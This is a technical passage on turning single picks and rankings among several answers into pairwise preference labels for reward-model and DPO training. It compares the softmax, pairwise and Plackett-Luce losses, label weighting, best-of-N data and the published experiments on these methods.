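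The rule about positions also depends on the noise in people's judgements. Under the flipped Gumbel noise described earlier, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that the analyst must pair an answer with every answer ranked *above* it. The valid single question would then be "Which answer is worst?" For noise that is symmetric around its mean, such as Thurstone's normal noise, only the full set of pairs from a full ranking gives a consistent estimator. If the noise were normal, no selection of labels from single picks would give a consistent estimator, even if the analyst replaced Bradley-Terry with the correct formula for direct comparisons.

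### Drawing one rejected answer at random

Suppose the developer keeps one label per choice by pairing the chosen answer with one rejected answer, drawn uniformly at random. The label "i over j" then appears with probability w_i / W × 1/(k-1), and "j over i" with probability w_j / W × 1/(k-1), where W is again the sum of the weights in the choice set. The odds of the first label against the second are therefore still w_i to w_j.

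The economist Daniel McFadden developed a more general version of this idea in 1978, when he considered how to study people's choice of home without listing every home available to them. The analyst can apply the softmax to the chosen home and a random sample of the others. If people follow the Luce model, this gives a consistent estimator as long as the analyst was equally likely to get the same group of homes whichever of them the person had chosen. If those chances are unequal, the analyst can correct for them by adding to each home's score the logarithm of the chance of getting that group if that home had been chosen. This correction works only if none of the chances is zero. A chosen answer and one random rejected answer form the smallest possible group.

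Drawing only one rejected answer loses precision. When all the answers are equally good, as calculated earlier, the draw keeps two-thirds of the information in a four-way choice and 56% in a nine-way choice. Keeping more of the rejected answers recovers most of the loss. Keeping two of the three rejected answers in a four-way choice retains 89% of the information, and keeping three of the eight in a nine-way choice retains 84%. A training program that passes over the data many times can also make a new draw on each pass, which comes close to using all k-1 labels.

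### Selecting the rejected answer by quality

Developers sometimes pair the best answer with the worst, because the difference between them should be clearest. People must then pick the worst answer as well as the best. Suppose they rank A, B and C by the Plackett-Luce model, with weights 4, 2 and 1. The probability that A comes first and C last is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The probability that C comes first and A last is 1/7 × 2/6 = 1/21. The odds of A over C in the best-worst pairs are therefore 8 to 1, while direct comparisons would give 4 to 1.

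The table shows what happens to all three pairs in 105 such rankings.

| Pair | Odds in direct comparisons | Winner against last | Winner against runner-up | Winner against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 to 1 | 20 to 6 (3.3 to 1) | 40 to 24 (1.7 to 1) | 60 to 30 (2 to 1) |
| B and C | 2 to 1 | 24 to 10 (2.4 to 1) | 6 to 5 (1.2 to 1) | 30 to 15 (2 to 1) |
| A and C | 4 to 1 | 40 to 5 (8 to 1) | 20 to 10 (2 to 1) | 60 to 15 (4 to 1) |

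Pairing the winner with the last answer exaggerates every difference, because a strong answer is unlikely to come last. When the weaker answer C wins, the stronger answer A usually comes second, so the developer seldom records C's win over A. Pairing the winner with the runner-up, which a developer might do to train on difficult comparisons, understates every difference for the same reason. The two errors cancel when the developer keeps both labels.

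The order is still right in every column, so a developer who only needs to know which answer is better may not mind the error. The error matters if the size of a score difference affects later training or if someone reads it as a probability. The problem also occurs with noise other than Gumbel. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that, with more than two answers, using only the pair of first and last answers gives an estimator that is inconsistent for every noise distribution that covers the whole number line.

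Using an existing reward model to select the worst answer can do more damage. Suppose that model ranks A above B above C, and the developer pairs each human pick with the rejected answer that the model scores lowest. Out of 700 choices, A wins 400, B wins 200 and C wins 100. The developer records these as 400 labels for A over C, 200 for B over C and 100 for C over B. There are no labels for C over A, even though people chose C 100 times when A was available. The pairwise loss keeps falling as A's score rises, so no finite score for A fits best. McFadden's correction can't fix this, because the chance of keeping the pair A and C is zero when C wins.

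### Choice sets of different sizes

If every choice set has the same size, all the labels can have the same weight. If sizes vary and the labels are unweighted, a choice among nine answers contributes eight labels and a direct comparison contributes only one. Under the Luce model, both kinds of data still lead towards the right scores, but weighting every label equally uses the data inefficiently.

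Khetan and Oh derived an upper bound on the estimation error and chose weights to make that bound small. For the answer at position p in a set of k, each label gets a weight of 1/(k-p). A single pick has p = 1, so each of its k-1 labels gets a weight of 1/(k-1), and the weights for each human choice sum to 1.

They tested the weights in a simulation with 1,024 items, whose scores they drew at random between −2 and 2. In one group, 1,024 simulated people each ranked their top eight items from a set of 128. In the other, 81,920 simulated people each picked one item from a smaller set. When those smaller sets were pairs, the mean squared error was roughly ten times as high with equal weights as with the recommended ones. With the recommended weights, the error hardly depended on the size of the second group's sets.

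The difference comes from the label counts. The 1,024 rankings produce about a million labels, so the 81,920 direct comparisons make up only 7% of the file and have very little influence when all labels are weighted equally. If we count each ranking as eight successive picks, the direct comparisons are 91% of all the picks.

When one answer is picked from k equally good answers, weighting each pair by 1/k is slightly better than weighting it by 1/(k-1). In this case, the slope of the unweighted pairwise loss is k/2 times the slope of the softmax loss. A weight of 1/k reduces it to half the softmax slope for every set size, so the weighted pairs balance large and small sets as the softmax loss does. With 1/(k-1), the ratio is 1 for a direct comparison of two answers but 0.56 for a nine-way choice, which gives direct comparisons somewhat too much influence.

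The next table compares the weights for random choice sets drawn from a large pool of equally good answers. Each figure is the share of the information in the original choices that the weighted pairwise fit uses.

| Weight of each label | As many direct comparisons as nine-way choices | Ten direct comparisons for every nine-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 60% |
| 1/(k-1) | 92% | 97% |
| 1/k | 100% | 100% |

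Khetan and Oh used 1/k in one of their proofs and called it slightly suboptimal. They were referring to their error bound, which also covers rankings and unequal scores, so this doesn't conflict with the table. Either weight removes most of the loss. A developer who has kept the choice sets together can avoid the problem by using the softmax loss.

### When the labels fit a Bradley-Terry model

Weights affect only precision if the labels fit a Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, weights also change the scores that the estimate approaches. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a test that starts from the labels and makes no assumption about who produced them. For a given prompt, let P(i, j) be the share of labels in which i is the chosen answer and j the rejected one. The labels fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly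 if and only if each answer has a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data:

P(i, j) / P(j, i) = h_i / h_j

Generating the chosen and rejected answers independently satisfies this condition. If the chosen answer comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one from p₋, the ratio is p₊(i)p₋(j) / p₊(j)p₋(i), which has the required form. The score of answer i is then log(p₊(i) / p₋(i)), up to a constant. Other processes can also produce labels that pass the test, but the odds for those labels always match those of some independent process.

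Labels from one choice set meet this criterion, even though the rejected answer always differs from the chosen one. Suppose a program draws one answer with the Luce probabilities and a second uniformly from the same set, and discards the pair if the two are the same. The remaining pairs have exactly the same distribution as pairs made by a Luce choice followed by a uniform random draw from the rejected answers. The formula gives answer i a score of log w_i plus a constant, which agrees with the earlier proof.

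Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. In the best-against-worst example, the recorded odds of 3.3, 2.4 and 8 to 1 pass because the unrounded odds for A over B and B over C multiply to exactly 8. But the ratio between the fitted weights of A and C would be twice the true one.

### How often each pair appears

When the labels fail the test, the fitted scores are a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to minimising the average discrepancy between the odds in the labels and the odds in the model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. (The discrepancy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

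Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in two-thirds of the labels for that pair. No Bradley-Terry model fits these results exactly, because the first two imply that A should beat C 80% of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted model has A beating B 61% of the time and C 72% of the time. If the pair A and C appears ten times as often as each of the others, these figures fall to 59% and 67%, even though people's preferences are the same.

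Strong answers appear in more of the converted labels than weak ones, so the scores of weak answers are less precise. In a simulation by Khetan and Oh, people ranked their top 16 items from sets of 128, and the errors were much larger for weak items than for strong ones. Placing the ranked positions at random throughout the list made the errors roughly equal.

The error also depends on how the choice sets overlap. Khetan and Oh tested both sets drawn at random from the whole pool and a chain of sets, each sharing only one item with the next. For scores chosen to be difficult, the chain's error grew with the number of items, because comparing items at opposite ends added up errors across many links. For randomly drawn scores, the arrangement made little difference. A developer who can choose which answers to show together should therefore prefer random sets, unless they want to measure a particular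 comparison.

### Best-of-N data with a perfect judge

Developers often build preference pairs without asking people. They sample N answers from a language model, use a reward model or another automated judge to pick the best, and pair it with a rejected answer from the same batch. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies two versions of this method. One draws the rejected answer at random, and the other uses the worst answer in the batch. The paper treats the judge as a noiseless oracle, so each answer has a fixed true reward and the judge always picks the answer with the highest reward.

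Under this assumption, neither version fits a Bradley-Terry model exactly. If answer i has a higher reward than j, i wins every comparison between them, so P(j, i) is zero and the ratio in the test is infinite. Widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so the fitted scores grow without bound unless the developer limits the reward model, in which case they depend on the limits chosen.

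To find out what such a reward model learns, Pukdee and colleagues analyse a simpler case in which the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample from the language model. This answer is sometimes better than the chosen one, so the labels go both ways, and independence guarantees an exact Bradley-Terry fit. The target score is the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears as the best of N than as a single sample. In a large pool where no single answer is common, this is approximately:

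score = (N − 1) × log(share of the pool that the answer beats) + constant

The order is always right, but the size of the differences depends on N. For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles of the pool, the fitted odds are 1.8 to 1 when N is 2, 5.8 to 1 when N is 4, and about 6,700 to 1 when N is 16, even though the judge always prefers the higher-ranked answer. When the developer draws the rejected answer at random from the same batch, and the reward model's scores have a fixed limit, the learned differences approach these targets as N grows. Best-against-worst pairs approach a different target, the logarithm of how much more often an answer is the best of N than the worst of N. That target also puts the answers in the right order.

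### Why larger batches both help and hurt

A larger gap between two answers' target scores makes estimation error less likely to reverse their order. Pukdee and colleagues call this gap the margin and show that it grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of answers in a batch. But a large N also narrows the range of comparisons. A batch can provide a comparison between two below-median answers only if its best answer is below the median, which happens in 25% of batches when N is 2 but only 0.4% when N is 8. When N is large, the winner is almost always one of a few excellent answers, so the data contain little direct evidence about how to order the rest.

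Both effects appeared in experiments on synthetic data with independently drawn rejected answers. When there were few labels, larger N gave higher accuracy, meaning that the learned scores put two test answers in the right order more often. With 8,192 labels or more, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value, and at 131,072 labels its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

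The researchers also used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge. They trained only a linear scoring layer on a frozen Llama model. With random rejected answers, 2,048 labels with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with N = 2 but required twice as many generated answers. Larger batches helped when labels were scarce, and smaller ones never overtook them. Pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one on small datasets and about equally well on large ones.

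Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are expensive. Their case is weaker if the judge can only compare two answers at a time. They state that a knockout tournament finds the best of N answers in at most log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 takes four rounds and 15 comparisons. The 2,048 labels with N = 16 would therefore require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 that gave the same accuracy with N = 2. The experiments also kept only one label per batch, so they don't show how N affects accuracy when a developer keeps all N-1.

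The mix of answers in the pool also matters, because the target scores of two answers are further apart when more of the pool lies between them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing how often they sampled answers of different quality, with N = 4 and random rejected answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, sampling more low-scoring answers improved accuracy and sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it. They attribute the gain to mediocre answers that fall between harmful and acceptable ones. On GSM8K, a dataset of math problems, sampling more top-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, perhaps because the important comparisons there are between correct solutions and plausible mistakes.

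### Why the two results do not conflict

The consistency proof shows that pairs from one choice set fit a Bradley-Terry model, while Pukdee and colleagues find that best-of-N pairs do not. The results differ because the proof assumes a noisy judge and best-of-N uses a noiseless one. Under the proof's assumption of Luce choices from a given set, a weaker answer sometimes wins, so every pair has finite odds, and these are the same in a set of 2 as in a set of 16. A noiseless judge is the limit of the Luce model as the weights move infinitely far apart. In that limit, the order of the answers remains correct, but the differences between their scores are not finite.

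Human choices are much closer to the noisy case. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so pooled human labels often conflict. The advice on N and on best-against-worst pairs therefore applies most directly to deterministic reward models, which pick the same winner every time they score the same batch. With human Luce choices, a larger set doesn't widen the true score differences, and best-against-worst pairs exaggerate them.

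The right source of rejected answers also depends on the kind of judge. With a noiseless judge, the Bradley-Terry fit is exact if the rejected answer is an independent sample, but not if it is drawn from the same batch. With Luce choices, an independent sample also gives an exact fit, but to the wrong scores. Suppose a language model writes three answers, with weights 4, 2 and 1, equally often. A person picks the better of two samples, and the developer pairs the winner with a fresh sample. In the resulting labels, the strongest answer beats the weakest by only 1.9 to 1, instead of 4 to 1. The winner may have beaten a weak answer, but the label records a win over a fresh sample that the person never saw.

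## What happens when a reward model is trained on the converted pairs?

If people choose according to the Luce model, a reward model trained on converted pairs should be nearly as good as one trained on the original choices with the softmax loss. But the pairwise and softmax losses adjust the scores differently, and a poorly implemented training loop can cause problems unrelated to how people choose.

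### The two losses side by side

For a single choice, write d_j for the margin over rejected answer j, meaning the chosen answer's score minus j's score. Both losses depend only on these margins:

softmax loss = log(1 + the sum of exp(−d_j) over all rejected answers)

pairwise loss = the sum of log(1 + exp(−d_j)) over all rejected answers

Suppose the chosen answer's reward exceeds those of three rejected answers by 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the negated margins are 0.135, 0.368 and 1, so the softmax loss is log(1 + 0.135 + 0.368 + 1) = log(2.503), or 0.92. The pairwise loss, summed over the three pairs, is 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.69 = 1.13.

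The pairwise loss is always at least as large as the softmax loss. It is a sum of logarithms, which equals the logarithm of a product, in this case (1 + 0.135) × (1 + 0.368) × (1 + 1) = 3.11. Expanding this product gives 1, the three exponentials, and products of those exponentials. The softmax loss is the logarithm of the same sum without the products, which are always positive. With only one rejected answer, there are no products and the two losses are equal.

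Many programs divide the pairwise loss by the number of pairs, which turns 1.13 into 0.38 and puts it below the softmax loss. A developer therefore can't judge which loss worked better from the loss values of two training runs, and has to score both models on the same held-out choices with the same measure.

### How hard each loss pushes

Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the scores of the rejected ones. Under the softmax loss, the downward push on rejected answer j equals the model's probability that j is picked from the whole set. Under the pairwise loss, it equals the model's probability that j beats the chosen answer head to head. Under both losses, the upward push on the chosen answer equals the sum of the downward pushes on the rejected ones.

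| Margins over the three rejected answers | Push on each, softmax loss | Push on each, pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 | 0.018, 0.018, 0.018 |
| 0, 0, −4 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.98 |

When the model scores all four answers equally, the gradients of the pairwise loss are exactly twice those of the softmax loss. This is the factor of k/2 from the calculation of standard errors, and a different learning rate would cancel it. When the model already scores the chosen answer far above the others, the two losses are almost identical.

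The losses differ most when the model scores a rejected answer far above the rest, as in the last row. The softmax loss then mainly lowers that answer's score and barely changes the scores of the other two rejected answers. The pairwise loss treats each pair separately, so it pushes those two scores down nearly 30 times as hard as the softmax loss does.

For any one choice, both losses raise the same scores and lower the same scores, but over several choices they can move an answer's score in opposite directions. Suppose B, one of the answers with a margin of 0 in the last row, also wins a direct comparison that the model already predicts by a margin of 2. That win raises B's score by 0.12 under either loss. In total, the softmax loss raises B's score (0.12 − 0.017) and the pairwise loss lowers it (0.12 − 0.50). Dividing the pairwise loss by three doesn't change the direction.

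A surprising choice also has more influence under the pairwise loss. If the model scores every rejected answer far above the chosen one, the upward push on the chosen answer's score approaches k-1, whereas under the softmax loss it can't exceed 1. An annotator who clicks the wrong answer in a set of nine could therefore move that answer's score up to eight times as hard as under the softmax loss. Dividing the pairwise loss by the number of pairs removes this difference.

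These differences affect how training proceeds, but under the Luce model both losses lead to the true scores given enough data. When choices violate IIA, both losses rest on a false assumption.

### InstructGPT and the shuffled pairs

In the best-known example of a practical problem with converted pairs, InstructGPT's developers split rankings of four to nine answers into pairs and at first shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, fitting the training labels at the expense of predicting new ones.

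This happens because shuffling repeats the data. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. If those pairs fall in different batches, the same text contributes to eight updates, and one pass over the pairs resembles eight passes over the answers. Changing this reward model's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training it for several passes quickly made its predictions on new data worse. Lambert writes that one pass is still the most common practice for reward models.

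The repeated labels also share the same errors. If the annotator chose A through inattention, all eight of A's labels record a win. The model may have learned from the first label to recognise A's text as a winner, and the second then reinforces this.

The developers fixed the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a batch. The program scores every answer and computes the loss on all the pairs before updating the model, so each answer contributes to one update per pass. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, with ties left out. The method also saves computation. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and the program scores nine texts instead of the 72 it would score if it handled each pair separately.

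The paper describes the validation accuracy and loss as "much improved" but gives no figures. It also doesn't separate the effect of grouping the pairs from the effect of changing their weights. The loss divides each prompt's total by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counts as much as a ranking of four, instead of six times as much as it would in a shuffled file. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, lists this equal weighting as a second benefit because it stops prompts with more answers from dominating the loss. But it probably counts the ranking of nine too little, since that ranking contains more evidence. The weights that Khetan and Oh recommend would give the two rankings totals of 8 and 3.

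### Overfitting is a separate problem from standard errors

Both problems arise because several labels share a source, but solving one doesn't solve the other. Putting the pairs in one batch doesn't change the total loss unless the pairs are also reweighted, so the best-fitting scores and their true uncertainty stay the same. A developer who groups the pairs but treats them as independent will still report standard errors that are too small.

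If 36 different people each compared one of the 36 pairs of nine answers, and their judgements were independent, ordinary standard errors would be correct. But each answer would still appear in eight pairs, so training on the shuffled pairs would use its text in eight updates, and a large network could begin to memorise it.

InstructGPT's finding concerned full rankings. In a single pick from four answers, the winner appears in three labels and each rejected answer in only one, so an answer appears 1.5 times on average, compared with three times in a full ranking. For sets of nine, the averages are 1.8 and eight. Because answers repeat less often, shuffling should do less damage. But the winner of a pick wins every label it appears in, which makes its text easy to memorise, while an answer in the middle of a ranking wins some and loses others. The prompt also appears in all k-1 labels.

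Shuffling labels from single picks probably causes some overfitting, but less than InstructGPT's developers saw. Grouping labels by choice is still the sensible default because it only requires a column recording which choice each label came from, and it reduces the number of texts to score in a four-way choice from six to four. The softmax loss groups them automatically because it uses all k scores at once.

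### Full rankings against split pairs

Zhu and colleagues studied how much precision is lost by splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT did. They assumed that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as the activations in a language model's last layer. One estimator finds the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. The other splits each ranking into all its pairs and finds the weights that maximise the pairwise likelihood.

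Zhu and colleagues proved that both the pairwise and the full-ranking estimators converge. With m features and n rankings, the error of each is at most proportional to √(m/n), with high probability. The bound for the full-ranking estimator has an additional factor of k², which makes it 16 times larger with four answers, but they attribute this factor to a loose proof. A further theorem shows that the full-ranking estimator has the lower variance in large samples. It is a true maximum-likelihood estimator and reaches the smallest variance, while the pairwise estimator's variance has the larger sandwich form.

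Their simulations support this result. They drew three features per answer and the true weights from a normal distribution, used rankings of four and nine answers, and varied the number of rankings from 10 to 500. Both estimators' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine answers than with four. The paper plots these errors but doesn't give their values.

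The gap can be calculated for equally good answers. Write H_k for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. The share of the information in a full ranking that the pairwise fit uses is then:

3k(k − 1) / (4(k + 1)(k − H_k))

This comes to 94% for four answers and 88% for nine, so the standard errors are about 3% and 7% larger than they need to be. Han and Xu's simulations, with sets of three to six answers of unequal quality, gave a similar difference of about 6%.

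### What carries over to single picks

The consistency result carries over to reward models because it follows from the cancellation within each pair, but the size of the efficiency gap does not. As shown earlier, when the answers are equally good and every set is the same size, the pairwise loss uses all the information in a single pick. An efficiency gap appears only when the scores differ and the reward model links them through shared features.

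We can see how large it can be in the simplest such reward model, where the relative positions of the scores are already known and training estimates only one number, a multiplier that stretches or shrinks them all. The table shows the sandwich formula's results for this case beside those for rankings.

| What the person supplies | Answers on offer | Share of the information that the pairwise fit uses |
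|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Four equally good | 94% |
| Full ranking | Nine equally good | 88% |
| Single pick | Four or nine equally good | 100% |
| Single pick | Four, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 97% |
| Single pick | Four, with scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 91% |

In the last row, the best answer is about 20 times as likely to win as the worst, and the pairwise fit still loses only 9% of the information. Collecting 10% more choices would make up for that loss. Other reward models and other mixes of answers will give different figures.

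Zhu and colleagues also analyse *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm infers what an expert values from the action the expert chooses out of all those available. These data are very close to a single pick, and the likelihood is again the softmax over the options. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the number of options, and they suggest splitting each observed choice into pairs to get a better bound. A better bound would not necessarily make the estimates themselves more accurate.

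Larger sets don't change the basic rate of learning either. Saha and Gopalan proved in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* that an algorithm shown only each set's winner cannot learn a ranking at a faster rate than one shown pairs. This fits the earlier calculation that a pick from equally good answers is worth fewer than two direct comparisons, whatever the size of the set.

Precise scores also don't guarantee a good language model. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best system by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. This happens because answers that rarely appear in the data can score far too high by chance. They propose lowering the scores of answers with little data before choosing the highest. Switching between the pairwise and softmax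 losses wouldn't supply the missing comparisons.

### The same choice of loss without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, involves the same choice between the two losses. It starts from the usual training objective, in which a parameter β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. For a given reward r, the best language model gives answer y this probability:

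π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

DPO uses this expression as the score. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of every margin, and a developer can use the remaining term in either loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, derives both a pairwise version and a Plackett-Luce version for full rankings.

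*C2-DPO* (2025) writes the ranking version as a sum of softmax losses, one for each successive choice in the ranking. A single pick gives only the first term. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, uses that term alone as its loss, comparing one chosen answer with several unranked rejected ones.

Stopping at the first term is exact when an annotator picks A and says nothing about the rest. The probability of that pick is the sum of the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every ranking that starts with A, which equals the softmax probability of A. The calculation gets harder when people mark several answers as good without ordering them. *Mult-DPO* (2026), which trains recommender systems, finds the corresponding sum infeasible to compute even for sets of moderate size. It replaces the sum with a simpler loss that, according to *Policy Optimization With Multiple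 Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), is never smaller than the exact one.

In DPO, the two losses start out pushing in the same direction. The language model usually begins as a copy of the reference model, so every score and margin is zero, and the pairwise push is k/2 times the softmax push. Common optimisers are largely unaffected by the overall size of the push. The losses begin to differ only as margins appear. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was at the start. In an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), raising the probability of each token by about 5% is enough to produce this change.

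*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) correctly points out that the Plackett-Luce loss carries more information than any single pair from the same list. Conversion keeps k-1 pairs from each choice, so this is not an argument against it.

### Experiments on the same data

Developers use both the Plackett-Luce likelihood and splitting into pairs to learn from rankings. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists these as the two standard methods. According to Lambert, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a reward model with the Plackett-Luce loss. Lambert adds that none of the many variations on the pairwise loss has become settled best practice.

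Controlled comparisons are less common. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) trained two language models, Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, with several DPO-style losses on the same data. They used eight of the nine answers available for each prompt, deliberately including the two best and two worst. Some answers came from the UltraFeedback dataset and the rest from a version of Llama 3 8B, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them all.

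A trained model's win rate is how often its answers beat those of the same model before preference training. Two automated judges compared answers to 1,968 prompts from the dataset, and GPT-4 Turbo compared answers to the prompts in two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and MT-Bench (80). The table gives the average win rate over the four tests.

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
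| Best answer against the worst | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| Best answer against each of the other seven | 58.1% | 79.2% |
| All 28 pairs | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| Plackett-Luce on the full ranking | 58.2% | 79.4% |

The second row shows the conversion this report examines, with the loss averaged over the seven pairs. For Mistral, it beat the single best-against-worst pair by about 12 points. For the much smaller Qwen model, the difference was only one point.

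Changing from pairs to the Plackett-Luce loss made far less difference. The third and fourth rows offer the cleanest comparison of the losses because both use the complete order of the answers. Plackett-Luce scored 1.1 points higher than pairs on Mistral and about half a point lower on Qwen. The lead on Mistral comes almost entirely from a five-point gap on MT-Bench, which has too few prompts (80) to measure such a gap reliably. On the other three tests, pairs scored 0.2 points higher on average.

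A whole-list loss and a pairwise loss gave the paper's best results, with nearly equal averages on Mistral. The paper's own method, which considers the whole list at once and tries to optimise a standard measure of ranking quality, averaged 80.9%. LambdaRank, a pairwise loss that gives more weight to the pairs that matter most for the same measure, averaged 80.7%. Another whole-list method reached only 77.5%. Both leading methods use ArmoRM's numerical scores, which an annotator's pick doesn't provide.

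Other comparisons have produced mixed results. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from the judgements of vision-language models, describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same feedback. The same paper cites Xu and Kankanhalli, who find that when preferences are nearly certain, a small change in one probability can cause a large change in another under both models, but prove that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive than Bradley-Terry. For example, if A and C each beat B 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even contest between A and C. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, the model predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time.

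### Where the gains come from

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a larger pool of rejected answers improves performance, because the worst answer is often too easy to tell apart from the best. Their Mistral result is better evidence for the improvement than for that explanation. Going from one pair to seven changed both the number of rejected answers and their quality, since the seven include strong answers that the single pair left out. The experiment therefore can't show which change produced the 12-point gain. The gain could also be specific to the larger model, since Qwen improved so little.

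In the best-of-N experiments of Pukdee and colleagues, the worst answer worked at least as well as a random one. This casts some doubt on the explanation based on quality, because the random answer should have won if the worst were a poor choice in general. However, they tested only how well a scoring layer ordered pairs of answers, while Zhao and colleagues trained whole language models and judged the models' output. An easy comparison may be adequate for training a scoring layer but less useful for training a language model.

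For human picks, theory also suggests that the number of rejected answers kept matters more than the choice of loss. Keeping one random pair from a four-way choice discards a third of the information when the answers are equally good, whereas keeping all three pairs and using the pairwise loss discards at most 9% in the single-pick examples above.

The gains therefore seem to come mainly from the additional answers, and only to a small extent from the loss. But the experiment by Zhao and colleagues used labels from a reward model that always ranks the same answers in the same way, and it didn't include the softmax loss on the winner alone. It provides little evidence about how the two losses perform when annotators are inconsistent or disagree with each other.

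A direct test would train one model with the softmax loss and another with the grouped pairwise loss, using human picks from the same choice sets and tuning each learning rate separately. A third model, trained on the winner and one random rejected answer, would show the value of the additional answers. A fourth, trained on the winner and the lowest-quality rejected answer, would show the effect of the rejected answer's quality. If the reward models predict about 70% of new choices correctly, detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy takes about 33,000 test choices per model, or fewer if every model is tested on the same choices.

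## What does the full choice reveal that the pairs do not?

The conversion loses nothing if each label includes an identifier for the choice that produced it. A developer can then recover the whole choice by grouping the k-1 labels that share an identifier and reading the winner from the "chosen" column and the other answers from the "rejected" column. Information is lost when someone deletes the identifier or a training program ignores it.

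Suppose one person picks A from {A, B, C} and another picks A from {A, D, E}. The file then holds four labels, with A over each of B, C, D and E. It would hold the same four labels if the sets had been {A, B, D} and {A, C, E}. Under the Luce model, this ambiguity affects only the error bars. If IIA fails, the choice depends partly on the other answers in the set, and the developer no longer knows which answers were shown together.

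### Two populations with identical direct comparisons

The following example compares two populations. It is not from the literature, but readers can check it by counting. In one population, all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.

| | All six rankings equally common | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
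| Any direct comparison | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| Picks from all three | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% |
| Share of its converted labels that B wins | 50% | 0% |

Direct comparisons between these answers, pooled over people, cannot distinguish the two populations however many are collected, but a few dozen three-way choices would. In the second population, B is a compromise that everyone ranks second. It ties with both rivals head to head, but it loses in every converted label that includes it because nobody chooses it from the three. Both the pairwise loss and the softmax loss keep falling as B's score falls, so B has no finite best-fitting score.

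B may or may not deserve a low score, depending on how much people like it, and neither format records that. Suppose people value their favourite answer at 1 and their least favourite at 0. If they value B at 0.8, a language model that always gives B averages 0.8, while one that always gives A averages 0.5. If they value B at 0.2, B is the worst of the three answers.

Three-way choices also leave out some preferences that direct comparisons record. If half the people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, A, B, the picks are again 50, 0 and 50, but now everyone prefers A to B.

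A developer with both formats can work out how common each of the six rankings is, provided that each person has a fixed ranking and always picks the highest-ranked answer on offer. Anyone who prefers A to B either puts A first or ranks the three C, A, B. Therefore:

share ranking C, A, B = share preferring A to B − share picking A from all three

This gives 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17 in the first population and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 in the second. Similar subtractions give the other shares. The method fails with four answers because their 24 possible rankings leave 23 unknown shares, while picks from every possible set of two, three or four answers supply at most 17 independent numbers.

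### Grouping similar answers

To use this extra information, the developer needs both the identifier and a model of choice that does not assume IIA. The softmax loss treats each choice as a whole, but it still assumes IIA.

The *nested logit* model puts similar answers into groups and lets their noise terms rise and fall together. Each group g has a combined weight:

V_g = (the sum of w_j^(1/λ) over the answers j in the group)^λ

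The probability that a person picks answer i from group g is then:

P(i) = V_g / (the sum of V over all groups) × w_i^(1/λ) / (the sum of w_j^(1/λ) over the group)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how distinct the answers in a group are. At λ = 1, the formula becomes the Luce model. When λ is near 0, a group of equally good answers is chosen about as often as one of them would be alone.

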